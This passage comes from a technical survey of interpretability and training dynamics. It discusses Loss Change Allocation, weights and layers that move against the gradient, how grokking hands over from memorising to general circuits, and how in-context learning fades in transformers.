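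Whether subcomponents appear to hurt a prediction can depend on which of them are switched off. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when the rest of the decomposed network is switched off. By that test, the other subcomponents seem to lower the probability. But when some of the others, selected by a search, were left on, the probability dropped below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that promote other words. A search for a set that could withstand such interference produced one with 150 subcomponents, but the probability still fell to 0.443 in the worst case found.

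Decomposing the matrices doesn't eliminate interference, because the subcomponents still pass information through the same narrow residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between subcomponents to interfere in the same ways as those between tokens and features. Bushnaq's group also found signs that certain subcomponents perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming signal is positive or negative. Olah and colleagues had described a simple version of this, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and a single weight doubles both. That weight is one unit if we count stored numbers and two if we count functions, and a harmful function could share a weight with a useful one.

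## Contribution during training and contribution at the end

An ablation measures what a component does in the finished network, not what it contributed during training. A component may have caused much of the early fall in loss but do nothing now, or it may be indispensable now even though its weights moved in the wrong direction for most of training.

### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

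Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the credit for a falling loss among individual weights. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, follows the weights θ along the path that training takes from the start, θ₀, to the end, θ_T. The total change in training loss is the integral of the gradient along that path:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L · dθ

The dot product is a sum over weights, so the integral splits into one term per weight. In a single training step, weight wᵢ has the share

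shareᵢ = (average of ∂L/∂wᵢ along the step) · (change in wᵢ)

The weights' shares add up to the change in loss. A negative share means the weight lowered the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for loss contributions. Weights that help only indirectly are credited too, since the gradient includes every path from a weight to the loss.

The method measures loss on the whole training set, so it is much slower than training. It also needs the average gradient over each step. *LCA* estimates this from the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, because the starting gradient alone is inaccurate. According to the paper's supplement, using only the starting gradient overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190% in one network, while the three-point estimate was off by 0.03%.

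The total change in loss depends only on the initial and final weights, but each weight's share of it also depends on the path between them. Suppose L = (1 − uv)², and both weights go from 0 to 1. If u moves first, the loss stays at 1 until v moves, so v gets all the credit. If v moves first, u gets it all, and if they move together, each gets half. Shapley values average over the orders in which the weights could move one at a time, whereas Loss Change Allocation uses the path that training took.

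### How a weight's movement can raise the loss

Plain gradient descent on the full training set changes wᵢ by −η · ∂L/∂wᵢ. If the step is so small that the gradient barely changes, then

shareᵢ = −η · (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

This is never positive, so every weight either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged at every step. The result follows from the update rule alone and says nothing about whether the network needs the weight. Harmful shares must come from departures from this ideal:

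- **Small batches.** The gradient on a batch can have the opposite sign to the gradient on the whole training set.
- **Momentum.** A running average of past gradients can keep pushing a weight after the current gradient has reversed. Adam uses one too, though its rescaling of the steps wouldn't reverse their direction by itself.
- **Large steps.** A weight can overshoot the bottom of a valley and climb the other side.

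Weight decay can also move a weight against the gradient, but Lan and colleagues trained without it. In small networks that classified digits and photographs, they found that between 50% and 58% of the weights that affected the loss helped reduce it in an average step. Individual weights also helped only about half the time. In a 20-layer ResNet, a type of image classifier, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

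Small batches explain part of this. When the group enlarged the ResNet's batches to a tenth of the training data, the proportion of helpful weights rose from about 51% to 56%. *LCA* tested only image classifiers, but *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) soon applied the method to translation.

### Layers that moved against the gradient

In the ResNet that Lan's group trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the harm from single weights did not average out in every layer. Over ten runs, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss on balance, while all the other layers lowered it.

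The group then froze the last layer at its random starting values. The other layers contributed less to reducing the loss than before, but the final training loss was lower. Freezing the first layer did not lower the final loss, because the other layers' smaller contributions cancelled the benefit. In another network, AllCNN, the last layer also moved against the gradient, but freezing it made the final loss worse. A layer's harmful contribution is therefore a reason to try freezing it, but doesn't predict whether freezing it will lower the final loss.

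Lan and colleagues suspected that the ResNet's last layer lagged behind the others. With the usual momentum of 0.9, each step uses information that is nine steps old on average. As they reduced this delay for the last layer only, its contribution changed almost linearly from harmful to very helpful, and neighbouring layers became harmful instead.

In the usual form of momentum, lowering it from 0.9 to zero also makes each gradient move the weights only a tenth as far in total, so this test may have changed the step size as well as the delay. But when the group cut the layer's learning rate to a tenth and left its momentum unchanged, the layer behaved much as if frozen, with a share near zero. Smaller steps alone therefore don't seem to explain why the layer became so helpful.

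The group also argued that batch noise couldn't explain the harm, since batch gradients point the right way on average. That argument is sound only for very small steps. For one weight with gradient G, curvature h and gradient noise of variance s², the average share in a step is

−ηG² + ½hη²(G² + s²)

With η = 0.1, G = 0.1, h = 1 and s² = 1, the average share is +0.004. Without noise it would be −0.00095. Noise and step size together can therefore make a weight's movement harmful, even without momentum.

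### Movement and presence

A layer that moved against the gradient may still be essential. The one-weight loss used earlier, L = ½(w − 1)², shows why:

| Start | End | Change in loss from the movement | Cost of removal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | +0.005 | 0.495 |

Loss Change Allocation compares the weight with its starting value, while ablation compares it with zero. In the last row, the weight's movement raised the loss, but setting the weight to zero would raise it about a hundred times as much.

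The ResNet's frozen last layer is a real example. Its weights never changed, so its contribution during training is exactly zero. But the earlier layers learned to produce features that suited its random weights. Setting the layer's output to zero in the trained network would give all ten classes equal probability and raise the loss from less than 0.1 to log 10, or 2.30 nats.

A component can also get credit for lowering the loss by shrinking to almost nothing. In the writer-and-eraser example, suppose the writer's strength and the fraction that the eraser leaves in place both start at 1, with a loss of 5. Small gradient steps shrink both together, and each component gets credit for half of the fall in loss. By the end, the writer adds almost nothing, and removing either component has almost no effect.

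### Splitting by direction and by training example

Researchers can divide the change in loss along any set of perpendicular directions in weight space, not just along single weights. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive points in training. It also splits the loss by token to show which tokens' loss fell with movement in each direction.

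This was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Tokens were grouped together if their loss fell in a similar way, and in the best group, 97% of the tokens required carrying a 1. The best group reached only 79% when the loss was split by single weights, and 51% when it was not split at all.

Movement along a direction often lowered the loss on some tokens and raised it on others. In a 40-million-parameter model of Wikipedia text, such movement raised the loss on about half of the tokens on average. One direction had opposite effects on two groups of similar noun phrases. Movement along 4 of the 30 directions raised the average loss, and Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded these because they believed such directions reflect oscillation rather than learning. Their findings therefore cover only directions that lowered the loss on average. The researchers also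 caution that one direction may combine several concepts.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) supports the view that much parameter movement has no lasting effect. In its experiments, confining updates to the sharpest directions partway through training stopped the training loss from falling, while excluding those directions let it fall as usual. In a related approach, *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) adds up the change in loss along the few directions that change it most at each step.

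*ExPLAIND* (2025) divides the change in loss among training examples, steps and parts of the network, and finds that the attributions vary substantially over training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extends this method, which splits each AdamW step exactly into the effects of individual examples, momentum and weight decay, and applies it to passages that Pythia models had memorised.

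For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation, and repeated exposure restored it. There was little such interference for memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer. The same weights can therefore be credited many times with the same reduction in loss, which is undone in between, so only the net total measures lasting progress.

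These results come from simulated updates at saved checkpoints, which left out momentum because the Pythia developers hadn't released the necessary data. Influence during training was still informative about the finished model. Eichin and colleagues identified a small set of influential parameters early in training, and intervening on them removed memorisation from the final model.

### Memorising circuits in grokking

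Grokking provides the clearest case of a circuit that lowered the loss and then became unnecessary. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, and only much later learns a rule that also works on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The final network represents numbers as angles at five frequencies and adds the angles.

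To follow the memorising circuit, Nanda's group deleted those five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss fell during the first 1,400 passes through the data, as the network memorised the examples. It rose over the next 8,000 passes, as the network came to rely on the general rule instead, while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. Performance on new sums improved only in a later clean-up phase, when the squared weights also dropped sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

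During such a handover, the memorising circuit can be nearly loss-neutral while it is still strong. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each circuit adds to the right answer's logit lead on the training examples:

| Lead from memorising circuit | Lead from general circuit | Training loss | Cost of removing memorising circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |
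| 1 | 12 | 0.000002 | 0.000004 |

In the second row, the memorising circuit keeps 60% of its original strength, but the increase in loss from removing it has fallen by a factor of about 280. As with other redundant components, removing both circuits would still raise the loss to 0.693.

If the lead never drops below 10 during the handover, the memorising circuit gets more than 99.9% of the credit for the total fall in loss, because it had nearly eliminated the loss before the general circuit formed. By the end of training, however, the general circuit produces almost all of the lead.

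*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network shifts from a memorising circuit to a general one when the first already fits the training data. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after every answer is right, while weight decay penalises the larger weights that produce them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a general rule doesn't. Above some critical amount of data, the network can therefore lower its training objective by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

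Weight decay needn't remove the less efficient circuit completely. Varma and colleagues use a simple model in which a circuit of strength s has a squared norm of

s^(2/κ) · P²

where P is its norm at full strength and κ describes how fast its output grows with its weights. The training loss depends only on the two strengths added together. If κ = 1 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, the penalty is lowest when that circuit supplies 20% of the total. If κ is 2 or more, the lowest penalty gives everything to the general circuit.

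Experiments supported the theory's predictions. Networks that memorised random labels needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general rule didn't. When Varma's group took networks that had learned the rule and trained them further on a small enough subset of the data, the networks returned to memorising and failed on new sums. The dataset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. Training can thus replace a useful circuit because the data changed, even though the circuit's rule still gives the right answer on every remaining example.

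The group also found networks that settled on a mixture of both circuits, though clear cases were rare (at least 6 in 200 runs). The critical size varied with the starting weights and the course of training, so the task alone doesn't determine it. The theory is also incomplete, since grokking can occur without weight decay. Barez and colleagues still describe competition between circuits as an explanation of grokking in their 2026 survey, and note that changing the size of the initial weights can induce or eliminate it.

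In Nanda's network, clean-up was not quite complete. Deleting everything except the five frequencies from the final logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder was harmful on balance. The loss was already so small that the reduction was only about 0.00000017 nats. This loss was measured on all possible sums, including ones the network hadn't trained on, so the result doesn't show that the remainder raised the training loss.

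### In-context learning that fades

A network can also lose a general ability and rely on memory instead. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. The network could label the last image by copying the label of a matching image in the sequence (in-context learning) or by recalling the label from its weights. Both strategies gave the right answer on every training sequence.

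To distinguish in-context learning from recall of information stored in the weights, the researchers tested the networks on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels, where only in-context learning could succeed. In-context learning appeared, then faded over a long training run while the training loss kept falling. By the end, the networks relied mainly on information stored in their weights.

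Weight decay didn't cause the fading, since these networks were trained without it. Moderate amounts of a similar penalty seemed to stop the fading altogether. Singh's group inferred that in-context learning needed smaller weights than recall did, so a penalty on large weights favoured it, as such a penalty favours the general circuit in grokking.

They suggest that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks, but extra width didn't consistently help when the task allowed only in-context learning. This suggests that width reduced competition rather than improving in-context learning itself. While both strategies work, removing the fading one might barely raise the training loss. But the experiments measured accuracy on special test sequences, not how ablation affects the training loss.

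A fading strategy doesn't necessarily leave idle components behind. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer attention-only network. The network ended with a hybrid strategy in which it recalled the image's label but could give it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

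The new strategy reused the second-layer heads that had carried out in-context learning, almost unchanged. To confirm this, the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, and every version from after the heads had formed behaved almost as before. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Sharing the second layer also helped in-context learning to emerge, because the slower hybrid strategy was already developing the heads that in-context learning needed.

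The network still needed its first layer. When the researchers removed that layer's influence on the information that second-layer heads copy, accuracy on sequences designed to test the hybrid strategy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% (guessing would give 50%). Yet a network with only one layer can learn the same strategy, so the drop reflects how this network developed rather than what the task requires.
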